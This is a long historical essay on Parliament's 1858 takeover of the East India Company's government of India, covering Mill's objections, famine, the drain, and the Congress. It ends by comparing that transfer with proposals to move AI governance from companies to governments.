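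The Commons debated the case on 8 July 1920, the first time members could vote on the Secretary of State's salary. Edwin Montagu, who held the office, had asked for this change, and both sides used it against him. Hansard records a Conservative asking the chairman for two votes, so that "the extreme left view" and the extreme right view could each have one.

Montagu told members that troops had opened fire 37 times during the 1919 disturbances and that the government had approved of 36 of those cases. It condemned Dyer because shooting people to teach others a lesson was "the doctrine of terrorism". He asked whether Britain meant to hold India by force or by the goodwill of Indians.

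Sir Edward Carson, the Ulster Unionist leader, replied that nobody in the House disagreed with the general principle. The issue was whether it applied to Dyer, whom no court had tried. Carson said that Dyer's superiors had approved of his action at the time, and that an "armchair politician in Downing Street" was now breaking him for an error of judgment. His point about procedure was fair, but it did not address Dyer's own account of why he had kept firing.

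Labour members, who thought the government had been too lenient, moved to cut Montagu's salary by £100 and lost by 247 votes to 37. Carson, who thought it had been too harsh, moved the same cut and lost by 230 to 129. Most of those who voted with Carson were Conservatives, although their leader, Bonar Law, had just defended the decision. Most of the 37 voted with Montagu this time, but he would have won without them.

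The Lords voted the other way. Hansard records that Lord Finlay, a former Lord Chancellor, moved that the government had been unjust to Dyer and had set a precedent "dangerous to the preservation of order". The Spectator called the motion "exceedingly sound". The last speaker before the vote said the real issue was whether the government would support officers who did their best in very difficult positions. The motion passed by 129 to 86. The division list in Hansard's *Punjab Disturbances* shows that Curzon voted with the government and Brodrick, by then Lord Midleton, voted against the government.

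The revolt came from Conservatives who disliked both Montagu, a Liberal minister, and the policy of Lloyd George's coalition. The coalition contained most Conservatives and many Liberals, so these votes were not between the two parties. Some of the hostility to Montagu, who was Jewish, was antisemitic. Members were also thinking of officers elsewhere in the empire, and in July 1920 many probably had Ireland in mind.

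The Lords' vote did not change the decision on Dyer, but it was still damaging. The Morning Post, a Conservative newspaper, raised about £26,000 for him. On 1 August Mohandas Gandhi began his campaign of non-cooperation with the government, and in his letter to the Viceroy he named the Lords' disregard for Indian feelings among his reasons. Mill had worried about what Parliament might do to India by acting on its sympathies, but in this case the Lords did harm merely by expressing an opinion.

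### Montagu's resignation

In March 1922 the Viceroy, Lord Reading, asked permission to publish a telegram in which his government urged Britain to soften its peace terms with Turkey. Many Indian Muslims regarded the Turkish Sultan as the head of their faith and were angry about the terms. Montagu agreed without asking the cabinet. Curzon, now Foreign Secretary and about to negotiate on the subject, was furious, and Lloyd George made Montagu resign.

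Conservative members cheered the news. Montagu told his constituents that Lloyd George, who had often ignored the cabinet himself, had sacrificed him to the Conservative right. He was probably partly right, since the coalition was close to collapse and few of its Conservatives wanted to save Montagu. But almost any prime minister would have dismissed a minister for publishing the Indian government's attack on the cabinet's foreign policy.

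His successor, the Conservative Lord Peel, kept Montagu's reforms. If party hostility to Montagu had been mainly about Indian policy, his departure would have been the obvious time to reverse that policy.

### The revolt against the 1935 Act

The longest party struggle over India began in October 1929, when Lord Irwin, a Conservative Viceroy now serving a Labour government, announced that India's constitutional progress should end in dominion status, the self-government that Canada and Australia had. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, joined the government in supporting him, but many Conservatives did not. Winston Churchill left Baldwin's leadership group over India in January 1931 and spent the next four years fighting the policy.

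The National Government, formed in August 1931 and made up mostly of Conservatives, drafted a bill to give the provinces elected governments and join them with the princely states in a federation. At the Conservative conference in October 1934, Churchill's allies came within 23 votes of defeating the leadership. In February 1935 the Commons gave the bill a second reading by 404 votes to 133. The opponents included about eighty Conservatives, who thought the bill gave away too much, and Labour, which wanted it to go further.

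Churchill also accused Sir Samuel Hoare, the Secretary of State, and Lord Derby, a Lancashire magnate, of persuading the Manchester Chamber of Commerce to tone down its evidence to the parliamentary committee on the reforms. The Chamber had withdrawn a prepared demand for more protection against Indian tariffs. Ministers had changed Indian policy to suit Manchester forty years earlier, but now they wanted the Chamber to keep quiet to avoid upsetting India. A Commons committee ruled that nobody had breached the House's rules.

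The bill became law that summer, so the revolt failed in its main aim. But it made ministers more cautious. They gave British officials and businesses extensive safeguards and left the words "dominion status" out of the Act. The struggle also took time. Too few princes had agreed to join the federation when war broke out in 1939, and the federation never came into being. A quicker start might have helped, though the princes had many reasons of their own to hold back.

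### What agreement between the leaders cost

Mill's forecast was mostly wrong, judged by whether the parties continued each other's policies. Conservatives carried the Indian Councils Act of 1892 with Gladstone's support, and a Liberal minister and a Viceroy chosen by Conservatives worked together on the reform of 1909. A coalition produced the reform of 1919, and in 1947 the Commons passed the Indian Independence Act without a division. Indians would have gained much less from these measures if each change of government had put them in doubt.

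But the leaders also agreed on policies that hurt Indians. Ministers of both parties gave way to Lancashire and refused to hold the civil service examination in India. Indians who objected to either policy could find sympathetic members of Parliament, but no alternative government that would change it. British voters could usually escape a policy they disliked by changing the party in power, but Indians could not vote in British elections, and on most questions a different result would have made little difference to them.

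Agreement also made Parliament less careful. The Company's last charter bill, in 1853, took four nights on second reading and eight in committee, and Macaulay, Disraeli and John Bright all spoke. The much larger reform of 1919 had its second reading in a single day. A joint committee then studied it closely, but the Commons spent only two days on the details that December and passed it on the third day. Only one cabinet minister other than Montagu took part. In 1935, when Churchill was trying to wreck the bill, the Commons spent weeks on the clauses.

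Party conflict could help or hurt Indians, depending on whether either side had taken up a cause that mattered to them. The Liberals had done so in 1880, and their victory ended a war that India was mostly paying for. In the 1930s the attack on India policy came from people who wanted Indians to have less power, and India was lucky that the party leaders stayed united.

The commission that the 1919 Act required shows the harm that close agreement between the British parties could do. Lord Birkenhead, the Conservative Secretary of State, appointed it in 1927, two years early, partly because he did not want to risk a Labour government choosing its members. To protect it from party attack, he drew its seven members from all three parties in Parliament. Sir John Simon, a Liberal, chaired it, and its Labour members included Clement Attlee, whose government later granted India independence. None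 of the seven was Indian. The Labour leadership accepted this, so Indians who objected had no large party at Westminster to take up their case, and the Indian National Congress and many other groups boycotted the commission.

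## Would the Company have governed better, and did the choice matter to Indians?

Mill's last forecast was that India and England would both suffer severely for abolishing the Company. Indians did suffer under the ministers who replaced it, but they had suffered in much the same ways before 1858. A minister was also responsible for the most damaging blunder of the Company's last decades. The Company would probably have governed a little better in some respects and a little worse in others. Indian reformers later objected to both systems because nobody in either had to answer to Indians.

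### The war of 1838 to 1842

In 1838 British ministers feared that Russia, working through Persia, would gain influence in Afghanistan and threaten India. Lord Auckland, the Governor-General, decided to replace the Afghan ruler, Dost Muhammad, with an exile who would depend on British support. Auckland's army took Kabul in August 1839. The Afghans rose against it in November 1841. About 4,000 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers retreated from the city that winter, and very few reached safety.

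Romesh Dutt (1904), in *The Economic History of India in the Victorian Age*, blamed ministers for this war and cleared the Company. Dutt had spent 26 years in the Indian Civil Service and was no admirer of the directors. He points out that the directors had wanted Sir Charles Metcalfe, a career official in India, as Governor-General, but the Board of Control refused. In 1835 their chairman, Henry St George Tucker, had persuaded the Board to accept that Persia was a European question, although India still had to pay £12,000 a year towards the British mission there. Tucker later wrote that ministers had found it "very convenient" to charge India for a move against Russia when they could have sent the navy to the Baltic or the Black Sea. Britain paid none of the war's £15 million cost, although the directors and shareholders protested.

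Sir John Hobhouse, the President of the Board, had sent his orders through the secret committee, and he later told a parliamentary committee that the war was his own doing. This supports Mill's low opinion of ministers, but it happened under the system he was defending. If ministers had the "deciding voice", as Mill wrote in the petition, the Company had not protected India from them in war, the business that cost most. His better argument was that the directors' advice and first drafts shaped the ordinary work of government. But the Council of India also had real influence over ordinary business for a generation after 1858, though very little over war.

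The directors did have one drastic power that the Council never had, the power to recall a governor-general. In 1844 they recalled Lord Ellenborough, Auckland's successor, against the cabinet's wishes, after he had annexed Sindh and fought a war in Gwalior. The transfer to the Crown took away a real restraint. But the directors could use it only after the damage was done, and Sindh stayed British after Ellenborough's recall.

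### Dalhousie's annexations

Lord Dalhousie, Governor-General from 1848 to 1856, annexed the Punjab and Lower Burma after wars. He also applied a rule known as lapse, which allowed the British to refuse to recognise an adopted heir and take a dependent state if its ruler died without a natural son. He took Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur in this way, and in 1856 he annexed Oudh on the ground that its king governed badly.

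London was consulted on most of these cases, so they are a fair test of Mill's expert body. The directors approved the annexation of Satara, though several recorded dissents. They refused to let Dalhousie take Karauli, a Rajput state, and recognised the adopted heir there. They also authorised the annexation of Oudh, which became the centre of the revolt a year later. Mill himself worked on relations with the princes, although he did not make the final decisions.

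The petition makes this record look worse. In it, Mill credited the Company's religious tolerance with keeping most Indian princes loyal in 1857, and said the outcome would probably have been very different if the princes had led the rebellion. Yet Dalhousie had spent eight years removing such princes, mostly with the directors' consent.

The economist Lakshmi Iyer used the lapse rule to estimate how annexation affected the people who lived through it and their descendants. Whether a ruler died without a son while Dalhousie was in office was largely a matter of chance, so annexation by lapse was close to random. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), she found that areas the British had ruled directly had fewer schools, health centres and good roads after independence than comparable areas that princes had ruled.

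The Crown behaved better on annexation. In her proclamation of November 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and said Britain wanted "no extension of our present territorial possessions". Canning then assured the princes that he would recognise their adopted heirs. The British took Upper Burma in 1886 but annexed no more large Indian states. The rebellion of 1857 probably explains this better than the transfer to the Crown does, since a surviving Company would have had the same reason to stop annexing them.

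### What the Company claimed for itself

In his memorandum of 1858 on the Company's achievements, Mill described thirty years of progress. India's exports had risen from £8.0 million in 1834–35 to £23.0 million in 1855–56. The Company had abolished customs duties on goods moving within India. In the North-Western Provinces, officials had spent about ten years and £500,000 surveying 72,000 square miles to establish who held rights in the land and what each village should pay. In 1889 the Secretary of State had officials write a similar account of thirty years of Crown rule, which they later extended to fifty years in the *Memorandum on some of the Results of Indian Administration*. Each government could list real improvements, as one would expect in a century when trade and technology were advancing almost everywhere.

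Dutt was much harsher about trade. He wrote that India had stopped being a great manufacturing country well before 1858, and he blamed a policy that kept Indian goods out of Britain with high duties while letting British goods into India almost free. Parliament set the British duties, and the Company asked it to lower them, so the directors deserve only part of the blame. Machinery probably mattered more than trade policy. According to Ideas for India's *Falling behind* (2018), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 10,000 hours of work in India, 2,000 on an early British machine of 1780, and 125 by 1825. A stronger Company might have slowed the collapse of Indian hand-spinning but could hardly have prevented it. It probably would not have saved India's cotton duties, which ministers later gave up to please Lancashire, because a minister could have rewritten the Company's drafts.

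The Company's experts were less scrupulous about opium than Parliament was. In the memorandum, Mill defended an opium revenue of £4 million to £5 million a year by arguing that foreigners paid nearly all of it and that nobody could reasonably accuse the government of encouraging a drug it taxed so heavily. His defence did not address the drug's effect on the Chinese, which the members who voted against the trade in 1891 had considered.

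### Income per head

Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta (2015), in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian income per head fell steadily in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then stabilised in the nineteenth. It fell from over 60 per cent of the British level in 1600 to under 15 per cent by 1871, mainly because Britain had grown much richer. The decline began well before the Company conquered Bengal in 1757.

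These estimates are too rough to show a change at 1858. An earlier version of the series had income per head falling by about a tenth between 1851 and 1871, which could have looked like early evidence of the harm Mill predicted, but the revised version shows it as stable. Figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which Swaminomics' *Raj review* summarises, show no growth between 1820 and 1870. Gupta (2025) explains in *An Economic History of India* that the Company's records are patchy and that systematic data begin only under the Crown, with district figures from the census of 1872 and regular crop statistics from 1891.

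The evidence for the later period is firmer. Ideas for India reports that income per head grew by 0.7 per cent a year from about 1870 to 1900, and by 0.1 per cent a year from then until 1946. Those rates amount to a total rise of about a fifth in the first period and about 5 per cent in the second. A supporter of the Crown could cite the first figure and a critic the second, but ministers were in charge throughout, so the transfer to Crown rule alone cannot explain both.

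### Famine deaths

Famine killed huge numbers of Indians under both governments, but the death tolls may be a poor way to compare them. The Bengal famine of 1770 came soon after the Company took over the province's revenues. Contemporaries thought it had killed as many as ten million people, which is probably too high. Another famine killed about 800,000 in the northern plains in 1837–38. Under the Crown, estimates of deaths in the famine of 1876–78 range from about five and a half million to more than eight million. Two more famines between 1896 and 1900 killed millions more, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and three million.

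The Crown's record looks worse on these figures, but officials recorded deaths far more fully after 1870, and nobody knows how many smaller famines the Company's officials missed. Drought usually triggered famines under both governments. Rapid population growth probably didn't cause the early famines, since the population grew by only about 0.27 per cent a year between 1820 and 1865, according to *The physics of large-scale food crises* (2018).

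Dutt thought the real cause was poverty. He argued that India as a whole grew enough food even in 1897 and 1900, but people whose crops had failed could not afford to buy it from elsewhere. His best evidence came from part of eastern Bengal, where the government sent him as a young officer to organise relief after a cyclone and storm surge destroyed homes and crops in 1876. The peasants there paid light rents and had savings, so they bought shiploads of rice themselves, and no general famine followed. But eastern Bengal was also unusually fertile and easy to reach by boat, which weakens the comparison with the dry interior.

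Under the Crown, the government of India learned something about managing famine. After the famine of 1876–78 it drew up famine codes, which listed the warning signs officials should watch for and set out when to open relief works. The codes did not prevent the famine deaths of the 1890s, but after 1900 India had no famine on that scale until the Second World War. The Company had never had such a system, and the Orissa famine had shown that relying on experienced officials, as Mill wanted, would not have produced one.

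### Taxes, debt and public works

| | Company's last years | Under the Crown |
|---|---|---|
| State's share of the rent of land in northern India | Reduced in stages from 83% to 50% by 1855 | 50% in principle, but up to 60% with extra taxes from 1871 |
| Salt duty on a maund (about 82 lb) | 2½ rupees in Bengal, less than 1 in Madras and Bombay | 2½ rupees in nearly all of India by 1888, 1 rupee by 1907 |
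| Public debt | £70 million in 1858 | About £140 million in 1877, £224 million in 1900 |
| Railways open | A few hundred miles in 1858 | About 25,000 miles in 1900 |

The figures for land and debt come from Dutt, who wanted lower taxes and chose examples that supported his case. About £40 million of the new debt paid for suppressing the rebellion. The Act of 1858 also made Indian taxpayers responsible for the Company's debts and for its shareholders' dividend. Dutt complained that the Crown had taken over an empire without paying a shilling and left Indians to pay the purchase price. Much of the later borrowing paid for railways, so India gained an asset from it.

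Railways may not have been the right asset to build. Ideas for India reports that between 1895 and 1935 the government spent 15 to 25 per cent of its budget on railways and only 3 to 5 per cent on irrigation, although the returns were similar. In 1935 canals and wells watered only a fifth of the cultivated land. The Company had opened the Ganges Canal in 1854, but it had also started the railways, and British investors and manufacturers would have pressed it to build more of them if it had stayed in power.

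The ministerial decision most likely to have harmed Indian farmers concerned land revenue. Farmers in most provinces faced a new assessment every twenty or thirty years and could not tell how much it would rise. Lord Ripon proposed that in districts already surveyed, the state should raise its demand only when prices rose. Dutt called this plan, which officials had reached after years of inquiry, a "masterly compromise". The Secretary of State rejected it in January 1885, the month after Ripon left India.

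The Company probably would not have accepted Ripon's scheme either. In 1793 its government had fixed the revenue of Bengal for ever, which Mill called "an important mistake". He wrote that the landlords had gained a fixed tax, while their tenants lost their customary rights and ended up much like the poor tenants of western Ireland. Dutt, however, thought the settlement had made Bengal's farmers the most secure in India. The department Mill ran had good reason to be wary of promises that limited future revenue, though he was not arguing against a scheme like Ripon's.

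### What else changed after 1858

The Company governed no part of India after the transfer, so there is no comparison that would isolate the transfer's effect. Much else was changing at the same time. Railways joined up markets that had been separate. The American Civil War cut off Britain's usual supply of cotton in the early 1860s and sent buyers to India. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, and the telegraph sped up travel and communication between India and London. By the 1880s, organised Indian politicians were also watching the government.

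The rebellion is the hardest of these to separate from the transfer, because it caused the transfer and also changed what any British government would have done next. It left a large debt, made officials more cautious about religion and the princes, and led the army to keep more British soldiers in India. Historians therefore cannot easily tell whether the transfer or the rebellion caused a given change around 1858.

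Much also continued as before, since the same officials still governed the same districts under mostly the same laws. Even Dutt, who thought Crown rule got worse, did not date the decline from the transfer. He admired ministers such as Wood and Northcote and Viceroys such as Canning and Lawrence, and thought it began only after their generation had gone.

The Company would have had to change too. Since 1853 the Crown had chosen a third of its directors, and ministers could have used private telegrams to bypass the directors as easily as they bypassed the Council. The elected directors might still have objected more loudly than the Council did, and Parliament might have resumed its charter inquiries. These gains would have been modest, and most would have come in the kinds of business where the Council was fairly effective until the 1890s.

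### The Congress of 1885

Many Indians welcomed the Queen's government. Dutt was a boy in Bengal when an official read out her proclamation in his town on 1 November 1858, and he remembered the day as one of the happiest of his boyhood. Hindus and Muslims cheered, and Brahmans held up their sacred threads and wished her a long life. Victoria had sent back the first draft and asked for one that was generous in tone and told Indians they would be equal to her other subjects. Reformers quoted the final proclamation for decades as a charter of their rights.

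The Indian National Congress first met in Bombay in December 1885, with 72 delegates. According to South Asian Britain, the Congress campaigned for its first twenty years for more autonomy within the empire, not for independence. Ramsay MacDonald, later Britain's first Labour prime minister, knew several of the Congress leaders and lists the first meeting's resolutions in *The Government of India*. The delegates asked for a royal commission on how Britain governed India, larger legislative councils, civil service examinations in both countries, and lower military spending. They also opposed adding Upper Burma to India.

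The Congress's second resolution called for abolishing the Council of India, a step it described as "the necessary preliminary to all other reforms". Mill had wanted a stronger council, whereas the Congress saw the retired officials who sat on it as the main obstacle to reform. The Congress was right to expect little from men who had made their careers in the civil service when it came to who should hold office in India. But the Council also resisted ministers over money and, in 1894, over cotton. Abolishing it without replacing it would have removed one of the few bodies in London that sometimes took India's side.

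British officials often replied that the Congress spoke only for a small educated class. This was true of its early members, but MacDonald answered that British liberalism had also begun with the middle and professional classes, and that workers joined later with demands of their own. Sir Syed Ahmad Khan, the Muslim educational reformer, raised a more serious objection, that elections on the British model would leave minorities powerless. The Congress chose a Muslim, Badruddin Tyabji, as its third president, but did not win Sir Syed over.

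### Naoroji and the drain

Dadabhai Naoroji gave the Congress its main economic argument. He was a mathematics teacher from Bombay who moved to England in 1855 as a partner in a trading firm. In the 1870s he estimated India's income at about 20 rupees (£2) a head a year, less than the prisons spent on feeding and clothing a prisoner. He thought India was poor mainly because Britain took money out of it every year and gave nothing in return.

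Naoroji's argument began with India's trade surplus. A country that regularly exports more than it imports, as India did, normally receives the difference in gold, silver or claims on foreigners. Naoroji said that part of India's surplus instead paid for pensions, salaries, interest and the costs of the India Office, all of which went to people in Britain. Indian taxpayers supplied the money but lost the benefit of having it spent or invested at home. Mill had noticed the same surplus in 1858, when he counted exports of £23.0 million and imports of £13.4 million. He treated it as a sign of prosperity and wrote that foreigners settled the difference in silver. Large amounts of silver did flow into India in those years, but that does not show that India received full value for everything it sent abroad.

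Dutt estimated the drain in the 1890s at more than £20 million a year. This included about £16 million that the government of India spent in Britain, a quarter of its revenue, and the money that British officials sent home. One of his comparisons is misleading. He wrote that the British, who earned £42 a head, were asking for ten shillings a head from people who earned £2, but ten shillings was the gain for each person in Britain. The cost to each of the roughly 230 million people in British India was less than two shillings, or about 4 per cent of the £2 income that Dutt gave.

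If all of it was a loss, it was still a heavy one for people with almost no savings. Gupta notes that historians dispute the size of the drain, largely because they disagree about which payments bought something useful. Dutt complained that Indians were paying the wages of the woman who cleaned the India Office, which are harder to defend than interest on a railway loan. He favoured a compromise that Sir George Wingate, a retired Bombay official, had proposed in 1859, in which India would pay its government's costs in India and Britain would pay those in Britain. The drain also began before Crown rule. By Dutt's reckoning, the Company had taken more than £150 million, so Indians had little reason to want the Company back.

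Naoroji spent much of his life trying to persuade British voters of this. In 1892 he won Central Finsbury, a London seat, for the Liberals by five votes, and he lost it three years later. In the Commons he had what Mill said Indians lacked, a voice that members could not help hearing. He helped win the 1893 vote on examinations and bring about the royal commission on Indian expenditure, but neither gave him much of what he wanted. In 1906, aged 81, he told the Congress in Calcutta that India needed self-government like that of Britain or its colonies.

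### Shareholders, ministers and taxpayers

Dutt partly agreed with Mill about the choice between the Company and the Crown. He reprinted long passages of the petition and called Mill's argument about weak councils unanswerable. He wrote that, after fifty years, many thoughtful people would think a strong, independent body could have restrained the minister and governed India better. However, the directors had represented their shareholders. Parliament could have replaced them in 1858 with a body that represented Indians, but it gave the minister a council that represented nobody.

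Dutt thought spending kept rising because none of the bodies that governed India answered to its taxpayers. The cabinet answered to British voters, the Council owed its seats to the minister, and most members of the Viceroy's council ran departments and wanted more money for them. To support this, he quoted Mill's warning that a nation governing another may keep it as "a human cattle farm" for its own profit. Mill had used the warning to argue for an intermediate body of experts, but Dutt used it to argue that Indian taxpayers should have representatives in the government, which follows more directly from Mill's own principle of responsibility to the governed.

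### Were Indians unfit to govern themselves?

Mill avoided Dutt's conclusion only by assuming that Indians could not yet govern themselves. He believed despotism was legitimate over a backward people if it improved them and prepared them for freedom. He did not think race fixed what a people could become. In the petition, he condemned the hatred of Indians that the rebellion had stirred up in Britain, and he praised British rule for not recognising a "dominant and a subject race". Yet in the same paragraph as that praise, he allowed English settlers whatever advantage they would naturally gain from their "superiority of intelligence".

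B. R. Ambedkar, who later led the drafting of independent India's constitution, wrote in *India on the Eve of the Crown Government* that the Romans had justified their empire by calling themselves a superior race with a higher culture and better administration. Later empires, he wrote, adopted the same excuse. The Company's defence in 1858 relied heavily on the last of these claims, better administration.

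Modern scholars disagree about how deeply this belief ran in Mill's thought. Uday Singh Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), argues that liberals such as Mill saw unfamiliar societies as childlike, at a stage Europe had already passed, and so felt little need to ask what those societies wanted. Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), criticises Mill for dividing the world crudely into civilised and barbarous peoples, when earlier thinkers had drawn finer distinctions and been more doubtful about conquest. Lynn Zastoupil's more sympathetic *John Stuart Mill and India* (1994) shows that Mill moved away from his father's contempt for Indian institutions and came to think that the British should work through them. This evidence suggests that Mill was a more thoughtful administrator, but not that he would have given Indians a say in when their tutelage should end.

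Mill's memorandum contains some of the best evidence against his premise. He reported that by 1858 Indian judges heard every civil suit at first instance in the Bengal and Bombay presidencies, and British judges heard only appeals. Mill called the creation of these courts the greatest practical improvement in the older provinces' justice. In Cuttack, villagers elected some of their own to collect the land revenue and answer for it to the government. This was a reason to start giving Indians power over budgets and laws, as the Congress asked 27 years later, though it doesn't prove that India could have run a national parliament in 1858, which few countries could.

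The premise also had a practical flaw, because the people who judged whether Indians were ready would lose their posts if they said yes. Officials had kept educated Indians out of high office, as Lytton admitted, so Indians had little chance to gain the experience they were said to lack.

Independent India held its first general election in 1951 and 1952. Every adult could vote, although more than four fifths of the population could not read. Gupta (2025), in *The Decline and the Rise of the Indian Economy*, finds that income per head, which had stagnated until the end of colonial rule, began to grow after independence. India has also had no famine on the scale of 1943, which Amartya Sen attributes largely to elections and a free press, since a government that lets voters starve can expect to lose office. However, world conditions were also better after 1947, and the new state inherited railways,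 courts and a civil service from the British. For most of the ninety years after 1858, the British taught very few Indians to read and let even fewer govern, which weakens any reply Mill might have made that those years prepared India to govern itself.

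## Is moving AI governance from firms to governments comparable to the transfer of 1858?

Moving control of AI from companies to a government would resemble the transfer of 1858 mainly for people in other countries, who couldn't vote for that government, just as Indians couldn't vote for Parliament. The government's own citizens would be much better placed because they could vote for it. Most proposals of 2025 and 2026 would also transfer much less control than Parliament did in 1858, and look more like the double government that Mill defended.

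### What writers take from the comparison

Several writers have compared technology companies with the East India Company, usually to warn about private power. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the Company, made the comparison in a New York Times essay in August 2026, which Common Dreams covered in *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* (2026). In the essay, which DT Next reprinted as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, he argues that the largest firms have begun to act like states. One of his examples is Elon Musk, who in 2022 declined to switch on his company's satellite internet near Crimea, which reportedly stopped a Ukrainian naval attack. Dalrymple concludes that states can control corporations if politicians have the courage, but that Britain took 85 years to bring the Company under control.

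He also concedes that the takeover of 1858 benefited the British state and not India, whose exploitation "continued much as before". He mentions this only in a parenthesis, though it matters a lot for anyone who wants to copy the takeover. He is wrong that the takeover broke the Company's monopoly on eastern trade, which Parliament had ended by 1833.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, calls the East India Company "the first company state" in a Bloomberg column, which ThePrint reprinted as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). He thinks governments should limit the AI industry's power now, because Britain acted only after the Company had ruled much of India for a century. But he describes the Company as answerable only to its shareholders, and omits that a government minister supervised it for its last 74 years in power.

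Other writers are more concerned about poorer countries. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that AI companies are repeating the Company's path from trade to government in countries that cannot inspect, copy or refuse their systems. Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026) makes a similar comparison. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) treats American technology firms as instruments of their own government, much as the Company was of the Crown. If that is right, formally transferring AI governance from the firms to Washington would change less for foreigners than it seems.

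AI companies still only weakly resemble a company state. None of them collects taxes, runs courts or claims to rule anybody. Srivastava, in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, used the records of 16,740 East India Company meetings between 1678 and 1795 to trace how the Company saw its own authority. As it grew through war, it stopped treating that authority as a privilege from Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as a right. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks an AI company might gain comparable power without claiming to rule. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could leave the police and the army relying on a single company's systems.

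Most of these writers are thinking of the eighteenth-century Company, which traded, conquered and had many shareholders in Parliament. By 1858 it no longer traded and could not send an ordinary despatch without a minister's approval. The case for restraining the earlier Company does not settle whether Parliament was right to abolish the later one, or whether a government today should take over an AI company.

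### Can the governed vote?

Mill's main objection to rule by ministers was that British voters would not feel the effects of bad government in India, whereas American voters do feel the effects of AI. Dalrymple cites a Gallup poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. He also reports that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 major data centres in the first three months of 2026. The House of Commons could put off discussing India until August because few constituents complained. Members of Congress would find it much harder to neglect AI, though voters who pay attention to it may still misunderstand it.

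People abroad are closer to the position of Indians in 1858. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI company, to cut foreign nationals off from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* adds that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by shutting out every customer.

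The restriction was temporary, and the government may have had good reasons for it. It said it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. American hospitals lost access too, but they could at least call their senators to ask about the reasons, while a hospital in Nairobi that used the model would have had no representative to ask.

Foreigners cannot vote in Anthropic's boardroom either. They can take their business to another company, which gives them a little more influence than Indians had over the East India Company's directors, but a government that controlled all the leading American firms could take that choice away. Some countries may therefore want an AI project of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build advanced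 AI together, partly to protect their sovereignty.

### Who has the expert knowledge?

AI companies probably know their own models better than any government does, just as the East India Company's officials knew India better than ministers did. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) separates this claim from the claim that the companies should therefore make the final decision on how people use the models. The paper accepts that developers have serious safety duties, but would normally leave the final decision on an important use to the organisation that deploys the AI and bears the consequences.

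The Orissa famine and the dispute over civil service examinations are reasons to keep the two claims separate. Expertise gave officials in India better information about some matters, but it also gave them an interest in the outcome of others.

Knowledge would also be harder to transfer now. In 1858 the government acquired nearly all the Company's experts at once, and few of them could have found another employer for their knowledge of subjects such as land revenue in Madras. AI researchers can resign and join a competitor. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose bringing researchers' pay into line with the civil service and letting those who object go elsewhere. They openly accept these departures, but if enough people left, the government would own the models without having the people who could build the next ones.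 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites the same risk as a reason even China, which has far more power over its companies, would hesitate to seize a leading laboratory.

### Is an AI company disinterested?

Mill's case for the Company fits AI developers worst on the question of commercial interest. He wanted the body that governed India to have "no duty to perform except to the governed", and thought Parliament had left the Company very little power to profit from bad government. That was too generous, since shareholders were still paid from Indian taxes and the Company's government still sold Indians salt under a state monopoly, but the Company had at least given up its commercial trade. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems whose safety they judge, and a competitor may release a model while they are still testing theirs.

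AI firms also have the political connections that the East India Company's directors had mostly lost. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for Congress in New York in 2026. The winner had co-sponsored a safety bill that the industry opposed, so the spending failed, but Mukunda thinks it will frighten other candidates. An article on The Living Library predicts that AI firms will build the systems, pay for the safety evidence, staff the advisory bodies and help write the standards that are meant to restrain them.

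A company with a commercial interest can still be more cautious than a government. Anthropic let the American military use its models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Last winter the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the President told federal agencies to stop using its technology and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Dalrymple points out that Parliament first intervened in 1773 to curb the East India Company's violence, whereas the American government intervened to remove limits Anthropic had placed on the use of its models.

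The directors had protested against the Afghan war in much the same way, but ministers fought it anyway. Both cases suggest that a company's scruples have some value but are unreliable, because a government can override them and the company can drop them when they become expensive. Dalrymple notes that OpenAI and Google have given up earlier limits on military work.

### No charter and no single company

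Parliament could take over British India with one Act because one company governed it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) begins by observing that frontier AI, the most capable systems, has no single centre of control. An agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind the others. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, and a supervisor inside the company cannot control those copies. If Washington took over the five best laboratories, customers could still download a somewhat less capable Chinese model. The Cairo Review expects that heavier government intervention will make such models more attractive.

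The legal position differs too. Parliament had granted the Company its powers to govern and could take them back, whereas AI companies own their models, which they built with investors' money. A government that took the models would have to settle the question of compensation. In 1858 Parliament settled it by making Indian taxpayers go on paying the Company's shareholders. Schneier and Sanders would have the government wait for the AI companies to collapse, which would avoid most of the expense, but neither company has collapsed.

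### Three degrees of transfer

Moving AI governance to the state can mean three different things. The government can regulate companies that keep control of their models. It can share control, for example by holding voting shares. Or it can take over the companies or merge their work into a single national project.

| | Who runs the work | What the government does | Nearest arrangement in India |
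|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | The company | Inspects, approves or forbids | Supervision by the Board of Control, 1784–1858 |
| Shared control | The company, with government votes on its decisions | Helps to choose policy from inside | The Company after 1853, when the Crown chose a third of the directors |
| Takeover | The government | Decides everything | The Secretary of State after 1858 |

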